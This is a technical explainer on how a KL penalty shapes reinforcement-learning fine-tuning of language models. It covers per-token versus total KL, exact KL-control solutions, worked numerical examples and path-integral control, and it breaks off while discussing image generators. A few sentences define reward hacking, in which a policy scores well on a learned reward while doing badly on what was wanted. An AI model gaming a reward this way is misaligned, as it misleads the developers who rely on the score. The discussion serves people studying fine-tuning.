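# Where KL regularization lets fine-tuning change a policy and where it holds it fixed

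## What the KL penalty is and what it is expected to do

A KL penalty is a term in a training objective that subtracts reward in proportion to how far a language model's output distribution has moved from that of a fixed earlier model. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers add the penalty when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, a scoring procedure rates it, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated text more likely. The penalty is meant to let the model improve at whatever the score measures while keeping the rest of its behavior roughly the same.

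### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, which here is the next token. The policy conditions on the *state*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) uses this setup for networks that compose melodies, with notes as the tokens.

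The next state is always the current text with the policy's sampled token added to the end, so the only randomness comes from which token the policy samples.

The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. When developers train on human preferences, it comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several responses a person would choose. For mathematics and code, it often comes from a program that checks the answer.

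The KL penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from a fixed model, the *reference policy*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Training normally starts from a copy of the reference, so the penalty is zero at first.

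### KL divergence in numbers

At a single state $s$, the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

For each possible token, the KL divergence uses the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is the average of these logs, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

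Suppose only two tokens are possible at some state, "No" and "Yes", and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the KL divergence between the reference and each of three trained policies, in both directions.

| Trained policy | KL, trained policy first | KL, reference first |
|---|---|---|
| "No" 0.5, "Yes" 0.5 | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| always "No" | 0.11 nats | infinite |
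| always "Yes" | 2.30 nats | infinite |

The direction of the KL matters, as the middle row shows. With the trained policy first, an outcome that this policy never produces has no weight in the average, so dropping "Yes" altogether gives a KL of only a tenth of a nat. With the reference first, the same change makes the KL infinite. The KL penalty in language-model training normally puts the trained policy first, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this as the default in popular training software. With this order, a policy that always does something the reference did once in a million times has a KL of 13.8 nats at that state, while a policy that stops doing something the reference did once in a hundred times has a KL of only a hundredth of a nat. The penalty therefore discourages new behaviors much more strongly than the loss of rare old ones, even though a developer may want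 to keep some of those.

A response contains many tokens, and the divergences add up in a simple way. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state the identity:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s_t)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $s_t$ the state before token $t$. The left side is the *total KL*, between distributions over whole responses. The right side is the sum of the *per-token KLs*, averaged over responses that the trained policy itself writes. A charge on whole responses and a charge at every token are therefore the same charge in expectation. (Training code has several ways of estimating it, and they do not all behave alike.)

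### A price or a budget

The standard objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the total KL:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The *KL coefficient* β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of departure from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used β = 0.1 when training a model to summarize news articles and β = 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of one across the reference model's outputs. One standard deviation of extra reward therefore offsets the penalty for ten nats at β = 0.1 and about 33 nats at β = 0.03.

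A fixed β does not determine how large the KL will be. If large gains in reward are available, the best policy under this objective moves a long way despite the penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on that policy as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KLs.

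The alternative to a penalty is a constraint, where we maximize reward while keeping the total KL below a limit of, say, ten nats. In theory, for any limit that binds, some β leads to the same optimal policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Nobody knows that β in advance, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues used a feedback controller that raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per adjustment. They aimed for 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

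The controller keeps the average KL near a target, but neither it nor a fixed β limits the KL for any particular token or prompt.

### Two meanings of "trust region"

People often say that the KL penalty creates a trust region, a neighborhood within which the policy can safely move. The term "trust region" has two meanings in this field.

A *reference penalty* penalizes departure from the fixed reference policy, which is the starting model. Because the reference stays the same throughout training, the penalty reflects the whole distance between the starting model and the current one.

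An *update trust region* limits how far one training update may move the policy from the policy that produced the data. Sampled responses are a good guide only to policies similar to the one that generated them, so an optimizer that takes several steps on one batch should keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, is the best-known method of this kind. Its usual form, clipping, takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Another form puts a KL penalty between successive policies. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped form exactly. The choice between clipping and penalizing therefore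 matters less than the choice of policy to compare the new one with.

A trust region on each update does not limit how far the policy can move over a long run. If a token's probability rises by 20% at each of ten updates, it ends about six times as high as it began, even though every update stayed within the allowed range.

Many objectives both limit each update and hold the policy near a reference. Brown and colleagues write out a version of PPO with one KL penalty toward the previous policy and a second toward the reference, each with its own coefficient. The same formula can sometimes do either job, depending on which policy goes into it. GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, originally had a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch in its controlled experiments, so there was no earlier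 model to stay near, and it used a penalty toward the policy that had just generated the data. When reward came only at the end of an episode, removing this penalty made GRPO collapse, with error rising over training. That is good evidence for limiting updates, at least in small models trained from scratch, but experiments with no earlier model can't test whether a penalty preserves a starting model's behavior.

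*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. Between resets, the penalty keeps the policy near its latest reference, but over many resets the policy can move as far from the original model as the reward pushes it. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage because they want to reach the highest reward efficiently. It is a drawback for someone who wants to preserve the original model's behavior, because the penalty no longer keeps the policy near that model.

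### From KL control to current recipes

The penalty comes from *KL control*, a branch of optimal control that penalizes KL divergence from uncontrolled behavior. Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov developed it in the 2000s. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in work presented in 2017, training networks to write melodies and propose drug-like molecules. Their rewards were hand-written rules that nobody fully trusted, and the researchers wanted the network to keep what it had learned from data. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to a pretrained language model, with rewards learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the output varied, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic. The second reason concerns *reward hacking*, scoring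 well on the measured reward while doing badly on what was wanted. A reward model trained only on ordinary text can give high scores to strange text.

Developers have since differed on whether to keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, keeps the reference penalty in its GRPO objective, alongside clipping against the policy that generated the data. It reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open model, describes removing the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement" while keeping the clipping. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with GRPO, then merging them by minimizing the KL divergence between a single student and more than ten of these teachers.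 In that merging stage, KL is the objective itself rather than a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

*Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course on post-training, describes a general movement away from the reference penalty in 2026, especially for agents that use tools over many turns. Lambert says the recent Kimi models have no reference policy. In Lambert's own project on terminal agents, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. These developers worry about failures caused by a gap between the policy being trained and the policy that sampled the data, so they have focused on update trust regions. Lambert also argues that rewards from answer-checking programs are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models, which weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty. Preserving earlier behavior is a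 separate reason, and a better reward for mathematics doesn't address it. Huang and colleagues note that there is little agreement on which objective to optimize, even among leading open models.

### The expectation

Developers who keep the KL penalty give preserving existing behavior as one of their main reasons. The objective penalizes departure from the reference policy at every token of every response, so the fine-tuned policy should stay close to the reference everywhere, with small changes spread across the text. On this view, the model keeps its conversational style, knowledge and refusals because changing any of them would increase the penalty.

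Penalizing KL at every token does not ensure that the policy changes only slightly at every token, because the objective contains only the sum. For sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of ten nats over continuations of 24 tokens, which is about 0.4 nats per token if spread evenly. But a policy could also match the reference exactly at twenty of those tokens and, at the other four, always pick an option to which the reference gave a probability of one in ten. Its total KL would be 9.2 nats, which is within the target.

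In their summarization results, fine-tuning changed the policy unevenly, even though β was fixed at 0.1 and each nat of KL therefore carried the same penalty on every article. The model trained on news articles learned to copy. Before reinforcement learning, 10.4% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, and afterwards 77.6% did. On the 297 articles that opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:", the figure barely moved, from 1.0% to 1.4%. A copied label makes a poor start to a summary, so there was little reward to gain by copying it.

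## Exact theory: the optimal policy changes where the choice matters

A KL penalty that works as designed can produce uneven changes like those in Ziegler and colleagues' news summarizer. In the exact solution to the penalized objective, the policy departs from the reference at the tokens where the choice affects future reward. The short derivation comes from KL control.

### A decision problem with an exact solution

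Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, considers an agent that moves at random between states and can change the odds of each move. Left alone, the system goes from state $x$ to state $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x)$. Todorov calls these probabilities the *passive dynamics*. The agent replaces them with probabilities $u(x'\mid x)$ of its own choosing, and each step costs

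$$q(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $q(x)$, which can be any function, is the cost of being in state $x$, and the KL term is the cost of changing the passive dynamics. The agent can't use a move that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, because the KL would be infinite.

Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ until the process ends. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the cost from one state through the costs from the states that can follow it:

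$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \Big\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\big[v(x')\big] \Big\}.$$

In most decision problems, finding this minimum means searching over the possible actions. Todorov avoids the search by defining the *desirability* of a state, $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$, which is large where the remaining cost is small. Since $v(x') = -\ln z(x')$, the two terms in the braces combine into one average:

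$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\left[\ln \frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the products $p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')$ summed to one. Call their sum $G(x)$. Dividing the products by $G(x)$ turns them into a probability distribution, and the average becomes

$$-\ln G(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot\mid x)\,z(\cdot)}{G(x)}\right).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $u$. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The optimal rule is therefore

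$$u^*(x'\mid x) = \frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}{G(x)}.$$

The agent takes the passive probability of each next state, multiplies it by that state's desirability, and rescales. With this rule in place, $v(x) = q(x) - \ln G(x)$, and exponentiating gives

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

This equation is linear in $z$, so a standard linear solver can solve it. Applying it repeatedly over future steps shows that $z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(-\text{total state cost})$ over trajectories of the passive dynamics. We can therefore find the best controlled behavior by averaging over passive trajectories. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same solution by treating a whole trajectory as a single choice. The best distribution over trajectories is the passive distribution multiplied by $\exp(-\text{total state cost})$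 and normalized.

### A coin and a shortest path

Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin that the agent can bias. Heads has a state cost of 1 and tails has a state cost of 0. The desirabilities of heads and tails are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and 1, so the optimal chance of heads is $0.37/1.37 \approx 0.27$. At this optimum, the KL is 0.11 nats and the expected state cost is 0.27, for a total of 0.38. The total would be 0.5 if the agent left the coin fair and 0.69, all of it KL, if the agent ruled out heads entirely.

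The second example is a walk on a small graph, where every state costs 1 per step except the goal, which costs 0. Under the passive dynamics, the next state is a random neighbor. At one state, colored green in Todorov's figure, both routes lead to the goal equally fast, so the optimal rule equals the passive dynamics and the action cost is 0. At another state, colored red, only one direction leads to the goal quickly. The optimal rule favors that direction, and Todorov gives the action cost as 0.6.

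The 0.6 seems to include more than the KL. Todorov's lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014), show total remaining costs of 2 at the green state and 2.6 at the red one. These values fit a layout in which the red state has two neighbors, one a step from the goal and the other a dead end. There, the optimal rule takes the good direction 93% of the time, with a KL of about 0.45 nats. The rest of the 0.6 is the expected cost of occasional detours, which the optimal rule allows because eliminating them would take still more KL.

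Both states have the same passive randomness and the same weight on KL, but the optimal policy has nonzero KL only in the state where the outcome depends on the next move. Kappen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a planning task in which a controller had to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring. Moving the first block left or right was equally effective, and the optimal control gave the two directions equal probability.

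### From states to tokens

For a language model, the reference policy supplies the passive dynamics. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so choosing probabilities for next states is the same as choosing probabilities for tokens. Costs are negative rewards, divided by β to put them in nats. If the reward $R$ arrives only at the end, the state cost is zero until then and $-R/\beta$ at the last step. In the supplementary notes to the 2009 article, Todorov derives the version for a fixed number of steps, which fits a response of bounded length.

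The desirability of a partly written response $s$ is then the reference policy's average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the ways of finishing it. Taking the log and multiplying by β gives the *soft value*:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the soft value of the text after adding token $a$. Todorov's optimal rule becomes

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad \ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}.$$

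The log-ratio at each token is the change in soft value from that token, divided by β. Brown and colleagues build a training algorithm on this relation, using the network's log-ratios as its estimates of how good each token is. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same token-by-token recursion and notes that, as β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary dynamic programming over the tokens that the reference policy can produce.

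The values have to be soft values. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that substituting the average reward under the reference policy gives a different policy, and so does substituting the ordinary optimal value, which leaves out the cost of future KL. (Zhang penalizes departure from the policy that sampled the data, but the algebra is the same for any fixed reference.)

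Suppose the reference is equally likely to write A or B. After B, the reward is always 0.5. After A, a later token determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and the reference makes each outcome equally likely. The average reward under the reference is therefore 0.5 after either token. With β = 0.25, however, the soft value is 0.83 after A and 0.5 after B, and the optimal policy writes A 79% of the time. It favors A because it can then make the rewarded later token more likely, whereas the reward after B is fixed. A token can therefore become more likely because of the later choices it allows, even if it doesn't raise the average reward under the reference.

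Zhang also warns that the token-level and whole-response solutions can differ when a model calls tools with random outputs, because reweighting whole trajectories would change the probabilities of those outputs, which the policy doesn't control. These tool-call steps need to be handled separately.

### How the total divides among tokens

The identity between the total KL and the summed per-token KLs, known as the chain rule, has a short proof. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the whole response is a sum:

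$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

We average both sides over responses sampled from $\pi$. The left side becomes the total KL. For each term on the right, we first fix the state $s_t$ and average over the next token, also sampled from $\pi$, which gives the per-token KL at $s_t$ by definition. Averaging over the states that $\pi$ reaches then gives the sum of expected per-token KLs.

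The proof holds for any policy, trained or optimal. As *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes, it requires counting the end-of-response marker as a token, because the probability of a complete response includes the probability of stopping there.

The states in this sum come from the trained policy's responses, so the KL at each state counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches it. Suppose the policy reaches some state in one response out of a thousand, and there it always picks a token that the reference would have picked 1% of the time. The KL at that state is 4.6 nats, but it adds less than 0.005 nats to the total.

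At the optimum, the per-token KL has a closed form. Averaging the log-ratio formula over the optimal policy's tokens gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[Q(s,a)] - V(s)}{\beta}.$$

If every token leads to the same soft value, the optimal policy matches the reference exactly and the KL is zero, however high the reference's entropy is. For example, a choice between two synonyms adds no KL if the reward is the same after either.

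When the changes are small, a simpler expression shows what the KL depends on. Expanding the soft value for small $Q/\beta$ differences gives $V \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Q] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(Q)/(2\beta)$. The optimal policy's average is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[Q] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Q] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(Q)/\beta$. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by β leaves

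$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(Q)}{2\beta^2}.$$

This is a case of a more general result. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL between nearby distributions is about half the variance of their log-ratio. This holds in either direction, so whether the trained policy or the reference comes first makes almost no difference for small changes.

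Suppose there are two possible tokens, the reference gives one of them probability $p$, and their soft values differ by Δ. The variance is then $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two tokens are equally likely under the reference and close to zero when one of them is nearly certain, and Δ measures how much the choice matters. The policy changes much only if both $p(1-p)$ and Δ are substantial. For Todorov's coin, the approximation gives 0.125 nats, and the exact value is 0.111.

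### One decision in a hundred tokens

In this example, the token at one position in a 100-token answer decides the reward. The reward is 1 if the policy writes the rewarded token there and 0 otherwise. The other 99 tokens affect neither the reward nor the reference's probabilities at that position, and β is 0.25.

At the 99 other positions, every token leads to the same soft value, so the optimal policy equals the reference there. At the decision, the reward multiplies the odds of the rewarded token by $e^{1/0.25} = e^4 \approx 54.6$. If the reference gives it probability 0.1, the odds go from 1 to 9 against to about 6 to 1 in favor, and the optimal probability is 0.86. The KL at that token is

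$$0.86\,\ln\frac{0.86}{0.1} + 0.14\,\ln\frac{0.14}{0.9} \approx 1.58 \text{ nats},$$

using unrounded probabilities. By the chain rule, this is also the total KL for the whole answer. A dashboard that reports the mean over tokens would show 0.016 nats per token, which looks like a slight adjustment everywhere.

The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.86 and a KL penalty of 0.25 × 1.58 ≈ 0.40, for a net score of 0.46. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.10. A policy that always writes the rewarded token scores 0.42, because its KL divergence from the reference is 2.30 nats.

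If the reference gives the rewarded token a probability of only 0.001, the same multiplication of the odds raises it to about 0.05. A policy that always wrote the token would have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, and the penalty of 1.73 would exceed the reward, so the optimal policy leaves the token rare. The next table shows the effect of raising the reward to 2 with β unchanged.

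| Reference probability | Optimum, reward 1 | KL, reward 1 | Optimum, reward 2 | KL, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 nats | over 0.999 | 0.69 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.58 nats | 0.997 | 2.28 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.99 nats | 0.97 | 4.32 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.16 nats | 0.75 | 4.61 nats |

Doubling the reward from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the one-in-a-thousand token from 5% to 75%. The two outcomes become equally likely at a reward of 1.73, and at a reward of 3 the optimal probability is above 0.99. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash, et al., 2026) makes the general point that linear differences in reward produce exponential differences in probability. This is a weakness for developers who rely on the penalty to keep an unwanted behavior rare. The protection is strong below a certain ratio of reward to β but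 weakens quickly above it, and developers seldom know in advance how much reward an unwanted behavior might earn.

The table also shows the limits of the variance approximation. The approximation predicts the most change at a reference probability of 0.5, but with a reward of 1 the KL is larger at 0.1 than at 0.5, and with a reward of 2 it is larger still at 0.001. Starting from 0.5, the policy can become nearly certain with a KL below 0.7 nats, and beyond that the KL can barely grow. When the reward is large compared with β, "undecided" therefore has a looser meaning: the reference needs to give the better token enough probability for the reward to raise it, while leaving it enough room to rise.

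So far the early tokens have had no influence on the decision. Suppose instead that the answer begins with one of two phrases, which the reference uses equally often. The reference gives the rewarded token a probability of 0.19 after the first phrase and 0.01 after the second, so the overall chance is still 0.1. With a reward of 1, the optimal policy uses the first phrase 88% of the time. This change contributes 0.32 nats of KL, and the later decision contributes 1.26 on average. The total is still 1.58 nats because the total KL at the optimum depends only on how rewards are distributed across the reference's responses. How that KL is divided among the tokens depends on when the text starts to affect the chance of reward.

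### One price for every nat

Each nat of KL from the reference policy lowers the objective by β, whatever the state. The optimal policy therefore moves away from the reference at each state until another nat would add less than β to expected future reward. Using little KL at some tokens doesn't let the policy use more at others, because the objective sets no limit on total KL for the tokens to share.

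A KL limit at each token would give a very different policy from a penalty on the total KL. In the first version of the 100-token example, dividing the 1.58 nats evenly would cap each position at 0.0158 nats. The probability of the rewarded token could then rise only from 0.10 to about 0.16, and the allowance at the other 99 positions would go unused. With a single coefficient on the total KL, it rises to 0.86. People who expect the penalty to permit only slight changes at every token have in mind something closer to the cap.

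If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy gives them the same relative odds as the reference did. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this holds at any β, so lowering β doesn't make a rare correct solution more common relative to a frequent one. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* makes a related argument for agents, where many strings can amount to the same action. The KL then splits into one part for the choice of action and another for the wording. If the reward depends only on the action, the optimal policy keeps the reference's distribution over wordings for each action.

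For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The total KL of this restricted model from the reference is the negative log of the reference's success rate. If the reference passes half the time, the restricted model always passes with a total KL of 0.69 nats, regardless of answer length.

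These guarantees hold only when the reward does not depend on the choice at all. A program that checks a final number gives the same reward whatever the tone, but a learned reward model scores the whole text, and its score may depend slightly on almost anything. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, if one style consistently scores a tenth of a standard deviation of reward higher than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are multiplied by 28.

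### From the optimum to a trained model

The formulas describe the policy that maximizes the objective. Training is an attempt to find that policy with a neural network and a finite number of samples. Zhang states that the log-ratio result for a fitted policy describes "an exact fit, not the outcome of neural optimization".

There is an exact measure of how far short a policy falls. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, prove it for discounted rewards, and for a response without discounting it reads

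$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Maximizing the objective is therefore the same as minimizing the policy's KL from the optimal policy. But a small shortfall in the objective doesn't determine where the two policies differ. At β = 0.25, a policy that scores 0.025 below the optimum has a KL of 0.1 nats from it, which could come from a tiny difference at each of 100 tokens or a sizable difference at one.

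The same formula shows why optimizers may miss rare behaviors altogether. In the 0.001 case with a reward of 1, the unchanged reference scores only 0.012 below the optimum, so there is almost nothing to gain. With a reward of 2 the gap grows to 0.34, but the token is just as hard to find. A batch of 64 responses to one prompt has about a 6% chance of containing it at least once. A training run may therefore leave a behavior rare even though the optimal policy would adopt it. If the behavior is harmful, missing it is luck, because a longer run or a different way of sampling could find it.

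Neural networks also can't set the probabilities at each state independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Dymetman studies what happens when the optimizer can't reach the ideal policy. In a toy problem with three passing answers and two failing ones, one candidate policy passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference's proportions among passing answers. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The objective ranks the second policy higher when β is small enough, which with Dymetman's numbers means below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that this preference can push real training toward a few answers, even though the unconstrained optimum described by the exact theory would keep the reference's variety.

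Using the formula in reverse, to infer each token's value from a trained model's log-ratios, can mislead if the model is not optimal. Do and colleagues prove that only an optimal policy has a log-ratio equal to its soft advantage ($Q - V$, computed for that policy) divided by β at every state and token. Partway through training, a token can therefore have a large log-ratio even if it matters little.

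Experiments with a related log-ratio show how misleading this reading can be. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities a model gave each token when it saw a helpful explanation and when it saw a misleading one. On competition mathematics with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the scores separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance. On biology questions with a smaller model, similar scores separated them well. In the mathematics runs, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for 57–71% of the total size of the token scores used in training, although the scores at those tokens were the least informative about the quality of the reasoning. Finding that a trained model changed mostly at uncertain tokens is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless the experiment also shows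 that the outcome depended on those tokens.

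## Path-integral theory: steps without randomness cannot be moved

How far a step can move for a given amount of KL depends on how much the reference varies at that step. For a choice between two tokens, this dependence was the factor $p(1-p)$. It is simpler in *path-integral control*, the version of KL control for systems that move continuously, such as robot arms and the image generators discussed below. In these systems, moving a step that has no randomness would take infinite KL.

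### Noise and control share a channel

Todorov writes the continuous problem as

$$dx = a(x)\,dt + B(x)\,(u\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega).$$

The drift $a(x)$ describes how the state moves without control or noise. The agent chooses the control $u$. The term $d\omega$ is Brownian noise, a stream of small independent Gaussian shocks, and σ is its amplitude. Control and noise affect the state through the same matrix, $B(x)$. In a point mass, for example, both are forces. They change the velocity directly and the position only through the velocity, so neither can make the position jump.

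Per unit of time, the state cost is $q(x)$ and the control cost is $\|u\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The control cost is a KL divergence. Over a short time $h$, the uncontrolled system has a Gaussian distribution over next states, and the control shifts the mean without changing the variance. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is $h\|u\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Halving the noise amplitude $\sigma$ therefore quadruples the cost of the same control.

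Let $v(x)$ again be the lowest expected remaining cost, measured in nats, so that the soft value is $-\beta v$. A push $u$ changes the expected remaining cost at the rate $u^\top B^\top \nabla v$. Adding the cost of control and setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal push:

$$u^*(x) = -\sigma^2 B(x)^\top \nabla v(x).$$

The optimal control points toward lower cost, and its size is proportional to the noise variance. As σ goes to zero, the control also goes to zero, however steep $v$ is.

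Because noise and control act through the same channel, the noise alone could have produced any path that the controlled system takes, though perhaps very rarely. The optimal process is again the uncontrolled one with its paths reweighted by the exponential of their negative cost. Kappen and colleagues show that path-integral control is the limit of their discrete formula when the noise is Gaussian and the steps become very short.

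We can therefore estimate soft values by sampling uncontrolled paths, as in the discrete case, without knowing the optimal control. The same paths also give us that control, because the optimal average first move is the average of the uncontrolled first moves, weighted by each path's exponentiated reward.

Suppose a particle starts at zero with no drift, moves for one unit of time with σ = 1, and receives a reward of 3 nats if it ends above 2. About 2.3% of uncontrolled paths do so. The average of the exponentiated reward is $0.977 + 0.023\,e^3 \approx 1.43$, which gives a soft value of 0.36 nats, and the optimally controlled particle ends above 2 about 32% of the time. A thousand simulated paths would include around 23 successes, enough for a rough estimate. With σ = 0.1, ending above 2 requires a deviation of twenty standard deviations, which has a probability below $10^{-88}$. No feasible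 number of samples would contain a success, and the optimal control would be practically zero, because the reward would have to be about 204 nats to make success as likely as failure.

### Three steps, one of them quiet

Suppose a process adds up three independent Gaussian steps with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1. Each has a mean of zero, and we want the expected total to be 3. If $d_i$ is the amount by which we move the mean of step $i$ and $s_i$ is its standard deviation, the KL is

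$$\frac{d_1^2}{2s_1^2} + \frac{d_2^2}{2s_2^2} + \frac{d_3^2}{2s_3^2}, \qquad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 3.$$

The split with the lowest total KL is the one where moving any step a little further would raise the KL at the same rate. For step $i$, this rate is $d_i/s_i^2$, so each $d_i$ is proportional to the variance $s_i^2$. The variances add up to 2.01 and the $d_i$ add up to 3, so $d_i = 3s_i^2/2.01$.

| | Standard deviation | Cheapest split | KL | Equal split | KL |
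|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1.493 | 1.114 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1.493 | 1.114 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 3 | 2.24 | 3 | 51 |

The equal split gives a KL divergence about 23 times the minimum, and almost all of it comes from the quiet step. Moving only the quiet step would give 450 nats. If that step's standard deviation were exactly zero, it could not move at all, and the minimum would be 2.25 nats, reached by moving the other two steps by 1.5 each.

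A KL penalty leads to the same allocation without anyone specifying the total. If each unit of movement earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.67, the optimal policy moves each step by $s_i^2/0.67$, which gives the numbers in the third column. The quiet step barely moves because moving it further would add more KL penalty than reward.

Fine-tuning can still change a step with little randomness if the outcome is sensitive enough to it, because the change depends on how much of the variation in future reward comes from that step. If later events multiplied the third step by ten, it would add as much variance to the outcome as either of the others, and the optimal policy would get an equal share of the total change in the outcome from it. The approximation from the discrete theory, $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(Q)/(2\beta^2)$, gives each step's KL exactly here, because the steps are Gaussian and the reward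 is linear.

### The starting noise in image generators

Diffusion and flow-matching models, the usual kinds of image generator, turn Gaussian noise, $X_0$, into an image, $X_1$, over many small steps. As with language models, a developer who fine-tunes one of these image generators for a reward usually wants the *tilted distribution*, which is the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A KL penalty at every denoising step seems the obvious way to get it.

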